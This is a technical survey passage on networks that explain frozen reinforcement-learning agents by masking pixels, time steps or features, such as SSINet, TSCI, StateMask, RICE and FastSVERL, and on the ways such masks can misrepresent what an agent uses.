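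The researchers have not used the word "causal" consistently. An early version of the SSINet paper had "causal features" in its title, but the final version has "interpretable features". TSCI used "causal" again, with a loss that, like SSINet's, compares the agent's outputs with and without the mask. Then in 2023 Yang and colleagues, including three of TSCI's four authors, wrote that matching actions can lead to "irrelevant and non-causal attention". By then they were looking for causes of the agent's reward instead of its action.

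### Scores and matched behaviour

To train the mask networks, Shi and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of 64 steps from each agent. That gives 640,000 states per agent, nearly 13 times as many as for SSINet. An Atari agent commonly acts on every fourth frame, so 64 steps last about four seconds. If every recording starts at the beginning of a game, the mask network is trained only on the opening.

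In the driving game Enduro, the masks highlight the other cars clearly in the last two frames of the stack and more faintly in the first two. Shi and colleagues take this to show that the agent relies on several views of the same car, from which it can get the car's direction and speed, and that older views matter less. They add that the first two frames may still be important, because their faintness depends on $\beta$.

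They repeated the test in which new policies learn a game from only the pixels a method keeps. The figures for SSINet and for Yang and colleagues' reward-matching masks come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Masks | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| TSCI | 2903 | 2517 |
| Reward matching | 2802 | 2561 |
| SSINet | 2755 | 2357 |
| SARFA | 2369 | 2085 |

TSCI beats SARFA by 23% on Enduro and 21% on Seaquest. It beats SSINet by 5% and 7%, and on Seaquest the reward-matching masks do slightly better than both TSCI and SSINet. None of these figures has a measure of spread, so the small differences among the three trained masks may well be due to chance. The table gives no good reason to think that separate masks for each frame select more useful pixels than SSINet's single mask.

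In a second comparison, Shi and colleagues tested the loss itself by training the same mask network with two other objectives. One came from CXPlain, an earlier trained explainer that also builds on Granger's idea. The other was an imitation objective, which treats the agent's action as a label to predict. They then let the agent play from the same starting point with full images and with masked ones, and measured at each step how much the two runs differed in action probabilities and value estimates. The runs differed least with TSCI's masks.

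These errors build up as the two runs drift apart, so the measure is demanding, although it rests on seven evaluation episodes. TSCI also does best on another measure, but this is to be expected because that measure is the error TSCI was trained to minimise, without the discount.

It is less clear why TSCI has an advantage than that it has one. To avoid relying on the optimal action, the researchers also applied Proposition 1 to the CXPlain objective, and they added a value term to both rivals. With these changes, the CXPlain objective compares the masked agent with the original at a single step much as TSCI does. For an agent without memory, the two would differ little except in how they weight and group the examples. The most likely source of a real difference is the agent's GRU, because TSCI trains on whole episodes while the rivals train on separate state-action pairs. Repeating the comparison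 on an agent without memory would test this explanation, since the gap should then nearly vanish.

### Covering parts of chosen frames

Shi and colleagues also tested directly how much the agent depends on each frame. They blacked out parts of chosen frames in the stack, without changing the agent, and recorded its return. They label each test by the frames they covered, numbered from 1 (the oldest) to 4 (the current one), so "34" means they covered parts of the last two.

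Covering frame 1, 2 or 3 alone made no obvious difference to the return, but covering frame 4, the current frame, lowered it. Covering frames 3 and 4 together lowered it further, and the agent came close to collapse when the mask covered frames 2 to 4 or all four frames. It did not collapse when the mask covered frames 1 to 3 and left the current frame whole. The researchers conclude that the current frame matters most and that older frames matter progressively less.

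The evidence that the current frame matters is good. The evidence for the ranking of the older frames is weaker, because covering any one of them had no visible effect. Covering frames 3 and 4 together clearly lowers the agent's performance, and covering frame 2 as well brings it close to collapse. Frame 2's information was therefore redundant rather than useless, a difference that can't be detected by covering one frame at a time. Part of the drop may also come from unfamiliar input, since an object that vanishes from only some frames of a stack is unlike anything the agent saw in training.

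The researchers then used TSCI to explain these results. When frame 3 or 4 was covered, the masks kept more of the earlier frames. The researchers describe the agent as shifting its attention to those frames to recover the lost information. However, they trained a new mask network for each pattern of covered frames.

They had a good reason to retrain, since a mask network trained on complete stacks might fail on stacks with black areas. But retraining means that both the agent's input and the network that produces the mask change from one picture to the next. Each new decoder starts from random weights, so even two decoders trained on the same complete stacks might produce different masks for frames 1 and 2. Training several decoders for the uncovered condition would show how large such differences are. Training one mask network on a mixture of all the patterns would remove the problem, because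 the same weights would produce every mask.

Even a shift that survived this check would not by itself show that the agent's attention had moved. The agent is frozen, so it computes the same function of its input as before. When the car is removed from frame 4, including the car in frame 3 lowers the rest of the loss by more than it adds to the size penalty, so the mask moves there. The loss would produce this shift for any agent with redundant inputs, whether or not anything inside the agent could be called attention.

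### Memory and stacked frames together

A recurrent agent should in principle be able to work out motion from frames it receives one at a time. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained four recurrent agents, which received one, two, three and four stacked frames respectively, and one agent without memory. They trained each agent five times. The recurrent agent with single frames did badly, and scores rose with each added frame. The agent that had stacked frames but no memory scored only slightly lower. They conclude that agents in visual tasks generally need stacked frames even if they have a memory.

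Hausknecht and Stone had found otherwise six years earlier. They replaced one layer of a standard Atari agent with a recurrent layer and gave it single frames. Over nine games, it did about as well as the agent with four stacked frames. It scored far higher on Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and far lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923), with no statistically significant difference on the other seven. In a version of Pong that blanks each screen with probability one half, the recurrent agent scored 12.1 and the stacked-frame agent scored −9.9. Also giving the recurrent agent stacked frames did not raise its scores on the games they examined.

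The two groups used different learning algorithms and different kinds of memory, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues suggest that a GRU loses information the agent needs for its decisions, and that an agent learns too little from rare rewards about what to store. Both explanations are plausible for their own agents, but Hausknecht and Stone's results show that stacking is not always necessary.

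Shi and colleagues also use masks to explain the behaviour of the recurrent agent with single frames. The masks lay mostly on the current frame, and even favoured its green background over the lane lines in earlier frames. They infer that the agent failed to connect one frame with the next. The agent's low scores support this inference, but the mask network may also have contributed to the pattern. Hausknecht and Stone found that in an agent with stacked frames, the convolutional layers respond to the ball's direction of travel. With single frames, those layers can't detect motion, so the recurrent layer has to do it.

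TSCI's decoder takes the encoder's features, which the agent computes before using its memory. Shi and colleagues gave the mask network no memory of its own, reasoning that its input already spans several frames. This is true when the input is a stack of four frames. But if the mask network for the single-frame agent also received one frame at a time, it had no information about motion or about what the agent remembered, so it could not have used a car's approach to mark the car as important.

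## Other networks trained to explain a frozen agent

SSINet and TSCI both output pixel masks for the action the agent took, and both train their mask network using the agent's gradients. Other networks instead score each moment of an episode or divide the credit for an action among features, and several of them learn without gradients from the agent.

### A map for every action

An SSINet mask keeps the parts of the image that the agent needs for its action, but it doesn't separate them from parts that would favour a different action. VisionMask, the mask network of Zuo and colleagues, outputs one map per action. For an agent with six actions, it produces six maps from each image, and during training the agent responds to all six masked images.

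Let $a$ be the chosen action and $z_{ij}$ the agent's raw score for action $j$ when it sees the image through map $i$. Training raises two shares:

$$\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

The first is the probability that the agent chooses $a$ when it sees only what $a$'s map keeps, which is close to SSINet's behaviour resemblance. The second compares the maps, since $a$'s map should raise $a$'s score more than any other action's map does. The loss also contains the masked-out term that SSINet lacks, which favours masks that leave the agent with near-uniform action probabilities when it sees only the hidden part of the image. A size term keeps the average mask value near a set level, such as 0.1.

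This loss does not require the map for an unchosen action to produce that action. When Mario jumps right, the map for "left" only has to support the jump less than the jump's own map does. It could mark what would have sent Mario left, or something irrelevant. Zuo and colleagues want to allow such maps to be blank, but their size term, as printed, penalises any distance from the set level, so it penalises a blank map too.

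The share of test frames on which an agent chose the same action with the masked image as with the full one ranged from 87.8% in the 3D shooter VizDoom to 99.6% in Seaquest. A mask can also reach high agreement by hiding little. In the same comparison, RISE, a method that covers the image with random masks and measures the effect, produced nearly uniform maps that still preserved the action in 80.5% to 92.6% of frames.

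VisionMask uses its own segmentation network instead of the agent's encoder, so the agent's feature maps don't have to be compatible with a decoder. Training still requires gradients through the agent.

### Masking moments instead of pixels

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) masks time steps because pixel masks don't show which of an episode's 2,000 frames an investigator should look at. At each step, its mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. An output of 0 keeps the agent's action, and 1 replaces it with a different action chosen at random. The importance of a step is the network's probability of keeping the agent's action.

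In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle at random for a few steps without affecting the point while the ball is flying towards the opponent. But a random move just before the ball arrives on the agent's side will probably lose the point.

Let $\eta_0$ be the expected return of the agent on its own and $\eta_m$ its expected return with some of its actions randomised. The objective is

$$\min\;\lvert \eta_m-\eta_0\rvert\qquad\text{with the average share of randomised steps at least } c$$

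Without the condition on $c$, a network that never randomised anything would be optimal, like SSINet's mask of all ones.

The absolute value makes training awkward. The obvious approach is to raise $\eta_m$ when it is too low and lower it when it is too high, but this can overshoot back and forth around the target. Cheng and colleagues bound each update instead. If $\eta_0$ is 10 and $\eta_m$ is currently 8, any new value between 8 and 12 is at least as close to the target, so an update may raise $\eta_m$ as long as it stays below $2\eta_0-\eta_m=12$. The procedure is:

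1. Let the agent play 500 episodes alone and average the returns to estimate $\eta_0$.
2. Let it play with the mask network switched on, and record the states, the mask network's choices and the rewards.
3. Estimate how much better or worse each choice was than the mask network's average choice in that state.
4. Update the mask network with PPO to raise $\eta_m$, with an extra term of weight $w$ that favours randomising.
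5. Adjust a multiplier $\lambda$, which grows when the predicted return exceeds the upper bound. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, step 4 lowers the return instead of raising it.
6. Repeat from step 2.

StateMask treats the frozen agent as part of the mask network's environment. The agent only has to receive observations and return actions, so StateMask doesn't need its gradients, weights or value estimates. It also needs the simulator and its rewards. An auditor who has a simulator but can only query the agent could therefore use StateMask, though not SSINet.

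### How well the scores pick out decisive steps

Cheng and colleagues tested ten games, from balancing a pole to StarCraft II. Randomising the steps that StateMask marked as unimportant changed the return by 5.17% on average, and by at most 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu. A small change is weak evidence on its own, because a network that randomised nothing would change the return by 0%. In five of the ten games they set $w$ to 0, so there was no reward for randomising.

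Their fidelity test is more informative. It takes the longest unbroken run of steps among those a method ranks highest, replaces the agent's actions there with random ones, and lets the agent finish the episode. If the run covers $l$ of the episode's $L$ steps and the return changes by $d$, out of a possible $d_{max}$, the score is

$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{max}}-\log\frac{l}{L}$$

If randomising 5% of the steps loses half the possible return, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. StateMask had the highest score in all ten games. The other three methods were EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded episodes; Value-max, which ranks steps by the agent's estimate of future reward; and LazyMDP, which ranks them by how far the best action's Q-value exceeds the average.

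The researchers also attacked the agent at 10% of the time steps, guided by each method's ranking. The table gives the resulting loss in win rate, in percentage points.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
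| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |

StateMask's lead is large in Breakthrough and Pong, but in StarCraft II and Connect 4 it is within the variation between repeated runs. The fidelity test also somewhat favors StateMask, because it is the only one of the four methods trained using random actions.

A high StateMask score means that a random action at that moment would probably have changed the outcome. It doesn't show what in the image led the agent to its action, so StateMask can complement a pixel mask but not replace it. StateMask also has the same problem with redundancy as a pixel mask. If the car can correct its course at either of two moments, the network can randomise the action at one and keep the agent's action at the other. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also miss a helpful step and a harmful one when their effects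 cancel out.

### A simpler objective, and what it assumes

The same group simplified the training a year later. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, assume that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Randomising can then never raise the expected return, so the absolute value is unnecessary, and ordinary PPO can maximise the masked agent's return. To prevent the network from keeping every action, they add a bonus $\alpha$ for each randomised step:

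$$R'_t=R_t+\alpha\,a^m_t$$

where $a^m_t$ is 1 if the mask network randomises step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Roughly, randomising pays when it lowers the expected return by less than $\alpha$. The paper's table of settings gives 0.0001 for all eight of its applications. In a game where winning is worth 1, the network should therefore keep any action whose replacement would lower the chance of winning by even 0.02 percentage points. A perfectly trained network would keep or randomise almost every step with certainty, so the finer ranking among the kept steps depends on training that has not fully converged.

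Training took 16.8% less time on average than with StateMask. For a simulated driving agent, training time fell from about 30.5 hours to 24.7. Fidelity scores were similar to StateMask's, and both methods did better than choosing steps at random.

The assumption is doubtful for bad agents. If a car has drifted onto the grass and the agent always steers further away from the road, a random steering angle would be better. Maximising the return therefore teaches the network to randomise these steps and mark them as unimportant, although they decide the outcome. StateMask's absolute value discourages this because it also penalises returns above the original agent's. The StateMask paper compared this objective with plain maximisation, which gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents.

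In one of their driving examples, the agent's car hits another car, and the network marks as critical an earlier moment, when the agent crossed two lanes into the other car's path. Under the objective, a high score means the network predicted that a random action would do worse at that point. The score therefore doesn't identify the lane change as a mistake, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the lane change caused the crash.

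A second, more convincing case involved an agent learning to modify malware so that a detector would miss it. The agent often repeated one compression step several times. The mask network gave only the first repetition a high score, while the environment gave all of them similar rewards. This led the researchers to a mistake in the reward, which compared each version of the file with the original instead of the previous version. After they corrected this and scaled up the intermediate rewards, a newly trained agent evaded the detector in 72.0% of cases, up from 42.2%.

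RICE is mainly meant to improve agents by restarting their training from critical states, but this also indirectly tests the explanations used to select those states. Restarting from the states RICE selected raised the driving agent's reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 16.3 for states selected by StateMask and 11.7 for randomly chosen states. On four simulated robot tasks, the choice of states made much less difference.

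*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) describes an approach that needs even less access to the agent. A network learns to predict an episode's return from a video of it, and a mask-based sensitivity analysis then finds the states the prediction depends on. These states are critical to the agent's success only if the network has learned what success depends on.

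### Credit for each feature

CXPlain, a 2019 explainer by Schwab and Karlen that was compared with TSCI, learns from a model's outputs alone. For each training input, the model runs once on the full input and once with each feature removed. A second network then learns to predict how much removing each feature increases the error. For an agent, the change in its action can replace the error. If the features are 48 blocks of 20 by 20 pixels, one frame from the car takes 49 passes through the agent, and 50,000 frames take 2.45 million. Once the explainer is trained, a new frame needs only one pass through it.

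Removing one feature at a time gives no credit to either of two redundant lane markings. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by also considering what each feature adds when others are missing. Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle up with probability 0.9 when it sees both the ball and its own paddle. Averaged over the situations it encounters, the probability is 0.1 if nothing is known, 0.3 if only the ball's position is known and 0.2 if only the paddle's is. The two features can become known in either order:

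| Order | Increase from the ball | Increase from the paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Ball first | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Paddle first | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. For $n$ features in a set $F$, with $v(C)$ the expected output when only the features in $C$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

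$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and the car's 48 blocks have about 281 trillion. Each subset requires computing a separate average.

### Networks that predict Shapley values

FastSHAP, a method for supervised models, trains a network to output all the values at once. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to agents under the name FastSVERL. Training repeatedly draws an input and a random subset $C$, and minimises

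$$\Big(v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\Big)^2$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the network's output for feature $i$. The draw excludes the empty and the full set, and weights the others to match the Shapley formula. A final correction divides whatever credit is missing equally among all features.

The Pong example has only two subsets to draw, the ball alone and the paddle alone, so the best outputs are $0.3-0.1=0.2$ for the ball and $0.2-0.1=0.1$ for the paddle. They add up to 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the correction adds 0.25 to each, giving exactly 0.45 and 0.35. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the corrected outputs are exact in general if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best solution, though a real network will only come close.

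A separate network must be trained to estimate the averages $v(C)$. It receives a state with the features outside $C$ replaced by a value that never occurs naturally, and learns to predict the agent's action probability on the full state. Several full states look the same once features are missing, so the best prediction is the average of the agent's probabilities over those states. Any error in this network's predictions carries over into the Shapley values.

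The agent never has to act on a masked state. A record of the states it visited and its action probabilities in those states is enough, without its weights, its gradients or further queries. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, 2023) set out the earlier theory. Zuo and colleagues had objected that this theory requires a model of how the environment changes from one state to the next. FastSVERL addresses much of this objection by learning from sampled states.

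The same network design can explain three quantities. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats them in a single framework: behaviour (the probability of an action), prediction (the estimate of future return) and outcome (the return the agent actually goes on to collect). Outcome is the hardest to compute because it requires the expected return if the agent lacked some features in one state and had all of them everywhere else, for every combination of state and feature subset. Beechey and Şimşek train one value network that takes the state and the subset as inputs, but training it requires experience of the agent acting with features missing, and existing recordings may contain little of that.

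For the rule "turn left if either marking bends left", Shapley values sensibly credit both markings, whereas an SSINet mask would keep only one of them. If the agent turns left in 20% of frames and the two markings always bend together, knowing either marking raises the probability of a left turn from 0.2 to 1, and each marking receives half of that increase, 0.4.

But the agent might ignore the right marking and steer by the left one alone. Knowing the right marking would still raise the expected probability to 1, because on these roads it gives the same information as the left one. Both markings would again receive 0.4. Shapley values of this kind describe how informative a feature is about the agent's action, which can differ from what the agent's network uses. Blacking out the right marking would show that the agent doesn't use it.

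### Refining the explainer on each image

*Learning to Explain* (Barkan, Asher and colleagues, 2023) trains a mask network, LTX, on a set of images to keep the frozen model's prediction with as small a mask as possible. For each new image, LTX then trains for up to 25 more steps on that image alone. If this doesn't improve the mask, LTX keeps the original one.

They tested it on ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The explainer starts as a copy of the transformer and adds a small network that scores each patch. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 196 patches, so the map is only 14 by 14 before interpolation enlarges it. One thousand training images, one per class, were enough for the first stage.

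On the transformer, LTX did better than six other methods on all four measures. When the researchers blacked out pixels from the most important to the least, the area under the curve for whether the model kept its predicted class was 11.2 for LTX and 17.0 for the best other method (lower is better). In the opposite order, it was 64.8 against 54.6 (higher is better). Part of the lead on these two tests comes from LTX running them during refinement and keeping the version that scores best. The insertion test, which tracks the predicted probability as the least important pixels are removed, is less closely tied to this selection. LTX still led on that test with the transformer, scoring 54.4 against 49.0, but with a convolutional network it was slightly behind the best other method, scoring 50.5 against 51.5.

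Barkan and colleagues explain only image classifiers. Applying their method to an agent would require replacing the class prediction with the agent's action. Refinement could then help with an unfamiliar bend in the road. It would take roughly 125 passes per frame plus the checks, compared with 769 for the blur method. Refinement also brings back the risk of masks tailored to one image's weak spots.

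In principle, LTX needs only gradients with respect to the input, but copying the transformer also required its weights. The table compares the model access each method requires and the computation it needs after its initial training.

| Method | What it masks | What it preserves or explains | Access for training | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSINet | Pixels | Action | Encoder, gradients, recorded frames | One decoder pass |
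| TSCI | Pixels in each stacked frame | Action and value estimate | Encoder, gradients, recorded episodes | One decoder pass |
| VisionMask | Pixels, one map per action | Chosen action | Gradients, recorded frames | One pass |
| StateMask and RICE | Time steps | Return | Queries, simulator, rewards | One pass per step |
| CXPlain | One feature at a time | Growth in error, or change in action | Queries | One pass |
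| FastSVERL, behaviour | Subsets of features | Action probability | Recorded states and action probabilities | One pass per action, plus the correction |
| FastSVERL, outcome | Subsets of features in one state | Return | Action probabilities, experience with features missing | One pass, plus the correction |
| LTX | Pixels or patches | Predicted class | Gradients, sample images | Up to 25 training steps |

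## How a mask can misrepresent the agent

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by removing features from its input. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they turn the measurements into feature scores or a selection of features. SSINet removes a pixel by making it black, and several of its possible errors come from this choice.

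### Features that are already black

A black pixel looks the same whether the mask keeps it or hides it, so the size penalty drops it from the mask even if the agent relies on it. Shi and colleagues brightened every pixel slightly to solve this problem in Tennis, and the masks then highlighted the players, the net and the ball.

The change reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a hidden pixel takes some replacement value $r_i$ instead of 0. The masked pixel is then $z_i=m_is_i+(1-m_i)r_i$, and for a greyscale image the loss changes with the mask entry at the rate

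$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}=(\pi_m-\pi_e)\cdot(s_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial \pi_m}{\partial z_i}+\alpha$$

The factor $s_i-r_i$ is the difference between the pixel and its replacement. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel gains 0.1, the factor is 0.1 for a black pixel and 1.1 for a white one. If the agent is equally sensitive to both, the black pixel's benefit is one eleventh of the white pixel's, and it disappears from the mask at a much lower penalty. The agent also receives brighter images than it did in training, unless the program subtracts the 0.1 afterwards.

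The formula shows that, for any constant replacement colour, masking a feature of that colour doesn't change the input, so the loss can't reflect the feature's importance. Grey replacements would fix this for black features but not for grey ones, which is a problem when the road is grey. One could train one mask network with black replacements and another with white ones, since no pixel matches both.

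### Blur, averages and invented pixels

Covert and colleagues consider a feature removed only if the model's output stays the same when nothing but the hidden values change. Painting an area black meets this criterion, because the agent gets the same black area whatever was there before. Blurring does not, because the blurred image still depends on the original. It removes fine detail but leaves large, smooth objects, such as mountains, recognisable. The mask can therefore leave out a wide band of grass that the car steers by, since blurring hardly changes the band's colour or position.

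| Replacement | What remains of the hidden feature | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | Black features vanish from the mask, and hard edges appear |
| One average colour | Nothing | Features of that colour vanish, and hard edges appear |
| Average of all recorded frames, pixel by pixel | Nothing from this frame | The average may contain the evidence |
| Blur | Large shapes and colours | The agent may still act on the "hidden" feature |
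| Patch from another recorded frame | Nothing | Seams and misplaced objects |
| Generated infill | Whatever the visible part implies | The generator may redraw the evidence |

The pixel-by-pixel average can produce a misleading mask when a car usually keeps to its lane. The lane markings are in roughly the same place in most frames, so the average frame contains faint copies of them. A mask could hide the real markings, with these copies in their place, and include the markings only when the car was out of position.

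Generated infill avoids most hard edges. A second model fills in the hidden area to fit the visible part, and the agent acts on the completed picture. But if the mask leaves a short piece of the white line visible, a good generator will extend the line, so the rest can stay hidden without penalty. The mask then marks only the smallest piece from which the generator can reconstruct the evidence. Infill also requires generating at least one picture, and preferably several, for each of the 1.5 million masked images in SSINet's training, because the same hidden area could plausibly contain many things.

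Covert and colleagues favour averaging the model's output over all the values that the hidden features could plausibly have, given the visible ones. They argue that only this approach agrees with the standard axioms of probability, which is a good reason to prefer it for measuring how much information a feature carries. For a frozen agent, however, it can credit a feature that the agent ignores, such as a lane marking, as Shapley values can.

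### Images unlike the training data

A masked frame from the car may consist of a few bright strips on black, a picture no road camera would produce. The output of the agent's network is unreliable for such out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to explainers that keep the original model and fill hidden areas with a default value. It names Dabkowski and Gal's mask network and CXPlain, and SSINet works the same way.

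Blacked-out pixels are unfamiliar input for the agent, and this can make a mask too large. If a black area beside the road makes the agent swerve as it would for an obstacle, the mask network has to keep the grass there visible to preserve the original steering. The mask then marks the grass as important, even though the agent may never use it in normal driving.

It can also lead to a small mask in the wrong place, because masking can create contrasts that are not in the original image. Suppose the asphalt has a brightness of 0.4 and the white line 0.9. On the full image, the line stands out from the road by 0.5. If the mask keeps a narrow strip of plain asphalt and blackens everything around it, the strip stands out by 0.4. An agent that detects lines by contrast responds to this strip almost as it would to a real line, and the mask network can put the strip wherever the agent is most sensitive.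 A short false line may then give a lower loss than the long real one. In that case, the agent steers correctly on the masked image even though the mask highlights empty road.

Dabkowski and Gal argue that one network can't tailor a mask to every image, but this only partly protects against the trick with the asphalt, because the trick isn't specific to one image. A network that can estimate the action from the full frame could use a few strips for all left turns and a few others for all right turns, and SSINet has about 47,000 updates to find them while the agent stays fixed. The loss alone doesn't prevent such drawings, but nobody has reported them in SSINet's masks, and the masks that Shi and colleagues describe follow real markings.

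Filling the hidden area with patches from other recorded frames makes this trick harder, because a strip of asphalt doesn't stand out when its surroundings are also asphalt. Smoothness penalties and coarse masks also help by limiting the shapes a mask can form. Training the model on incomplete inputs from the start would teach it to treat the replacement value as missing, but this isn't possible with a frozen agent.

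Even a model that handles missing inputs well can respond to the wrong evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks (2023)* describes attempts to make a fixed text classifier predict a chosen label by showing it only words selected from the text for that purpose. With access to the classifier, the researchers could find a single word that made it predict the label they wanted. In a second attempt, they chose words by how strongly each is associated with a label, and ten such words from a film review were enough for the classifier to recover the label with 83.7% accuracy.

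*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a simple example, the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer can infer from "not great" that the reviewer disliked the film, then display "terrible" because that word on its own is a stronger sign of a bad review. In a driving task, a mask network could similarly detect a bend from the white line, then keep only a piece of fence that happens to make the agent turn left.

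### Answers encoded in the choice of pixels

The problem is worse when the model that receives the masked image can learn. L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) train two networks together. A selector chooses which features to keep, and a predictor estimates the label from the kept features. L2X fixes the number of features in advance, whereas INVASE charges for each one. The joint objective is to maximise

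$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the input with the other features masked, and $R$ grows with the number of features kept.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this objective can favour a useless explanation. Suppose the input determines the label exactly and there are no more classes than features. Then the best solution keeps at most one feature, whatever the label really depends on. The proof treats the selection as a code:

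1. The selector receives the full input, so it can work out the label itself.
2. It assigns each class its own pixel, for example pixel 17 for the digit 3, and keeps only that pixel.
3. The predictor learns the assignment and names the class from the position of the kept pixel, ignoring its brightness.
4. Prediction is now perfect. Keeping a second pixel would increase the penalty without improving anything, so no larger selection can be optimal.

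An image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Keeping at most one pixel allows 785 selections, far more than the ten needed to encode the digit. Keeping at most two allows 307,721, enough to also encode how uncertain the selector is.

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same selections to a separate model trained on random subsets of pixels, which had not learned to infer the digit from L2X's choice of pixel. Its accuracy was 11.4%, close to random guessing among ten digits. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3% in the same test.

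REAL-X, the proposed remedy, trains the predictor on random selections, keeping each feature half the time, and doesn't let it adapt to the selector. On MNIST, its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate model. The gap suggests that REAL-X still depends somewhat on the particular predictor, but far less than the joint methods do. Two radiologists also compared selections on 50 chest X-rays and almost always ranked REAL-X first, but they judged whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, not whether the model had used them.

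### Which of these problems carry over to a frozen agent

The proof depends on step 3, in which the predictor learns the code, but a frozen agent doesn't learn. If pixel 17 on a black background doesn't already make the agent turn left, training the mask network won't change that. So the theorem doesn't apply to SSINet, and there is no reason to expect its best mask to shrink to one arbitrary pixel.

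Because the agent is frozen, the mask network can use only signals to which the agent already responds, such as the false line of asphalt. How much this limits the mask network depends on the agent. An agent that responds erratically to black images offers more of these signals.

Encoding can also matter after the mask network is trained, if a new policy learns from its masks. If the mask has one outline before left turns and another before right turns, the new policy can use the outline as a signal. A high return then no longer shows that the visible pixels contain the evidence. The new policies that Shi and colleagues trained on only the kept pixels could have learned such a code, and so could agents such as MaDi's, which learn together with their masks.

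Puli and colleagues define encoding independently of how the predictor was trained. A selection encodes if knowing *which* features the explainer selected changes the probability of the label, even when the values of those features are already known. Their example uses three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c=1$, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9; otherwise it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. An explainer displays $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$. Seeing $a=1$ by itself gives a probability of 0.7 that the label is 1, since half the time the label depends on $b$ instead. But the selection of $a$ also reveals that $c=1$, which the explanation doesn't show, and this raises the probability to 0.9.

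By this definition, ordinary saliency methods for trained models can also encode. *Saliency Methods are Encoders (2024)* tested several on artificial logic tasks where the relevant inputs are known. On simple tasks, methods such as integrated gradients and KernelSHAP rarely put information into irrelevant inputs. On tasks that combined inputs in more complicated ways, including one built on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), the masks consistently did. The tests did not use game images, but agents also combine features in complicated ways.

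### Features that only choose between branches

The coin $c$ is a branch feature, which means it determines which other feature matters and has no further effect. Jethani and colleagues prove that if each branch uses a different set of features, the joint objective leaves the branch feature out. The predictor can infer the branch from the set it receives, so including the branch feature would only add to the penalty. Their medical example is troponin, a blood value that signals heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value makes a cardiac scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan omits the troponin value that made the scan relevant.

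Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which one of eleven inputs determined which of two formulas applied. REAL-X selected that input every time, L2X in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. According to the theory, the joint methods, L2X and INVASE, should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference between the prediction and the results to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed quota of features, which may leave room for an extra one.

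A frozen agent can't infer the branch from the selection because it has to evaluate the branch feature itself, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent follows the left road marking if a roadside lamp is lit and the right marking otherwise. It turns if that marking bends and drives straight on if it doesn't. Suppose also that the agent treats a blacked-out lamp as unlit and a blacked-out marking as straight. The table gives the smallest mask that guarantees the original action, first with black replacements and then with replacements drawn at random from other frames.

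| Lamp | Left marking | Right marking | Action | Kept with black | Kept with random replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit | Either | Straight | Straight on | Nothing | Lamp and right |
| Unlit | Either | Bends | Turn | Right | Lamp and right |
| Lit | Straight | Either | Straight on | Nothing | Lamp and left |
| Lit | Bends | Straight | Turn | Lamp and left | Lamp and left |
| Lit | Bends | Bends | Turn | Right | Lamp and left |

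Each "either" covers two cases, so there are eight equally likely combinations. Switching the lamp would change the action in the four where the markings differ, but with black replacements the lamp appears in the mask in only one. The mask in the last row is misleading because it shows the right marking, although the lit lamp had made the agent follow the left one. Hiding the lamp made the agent follow the right marking instead, which happened to give the same action.

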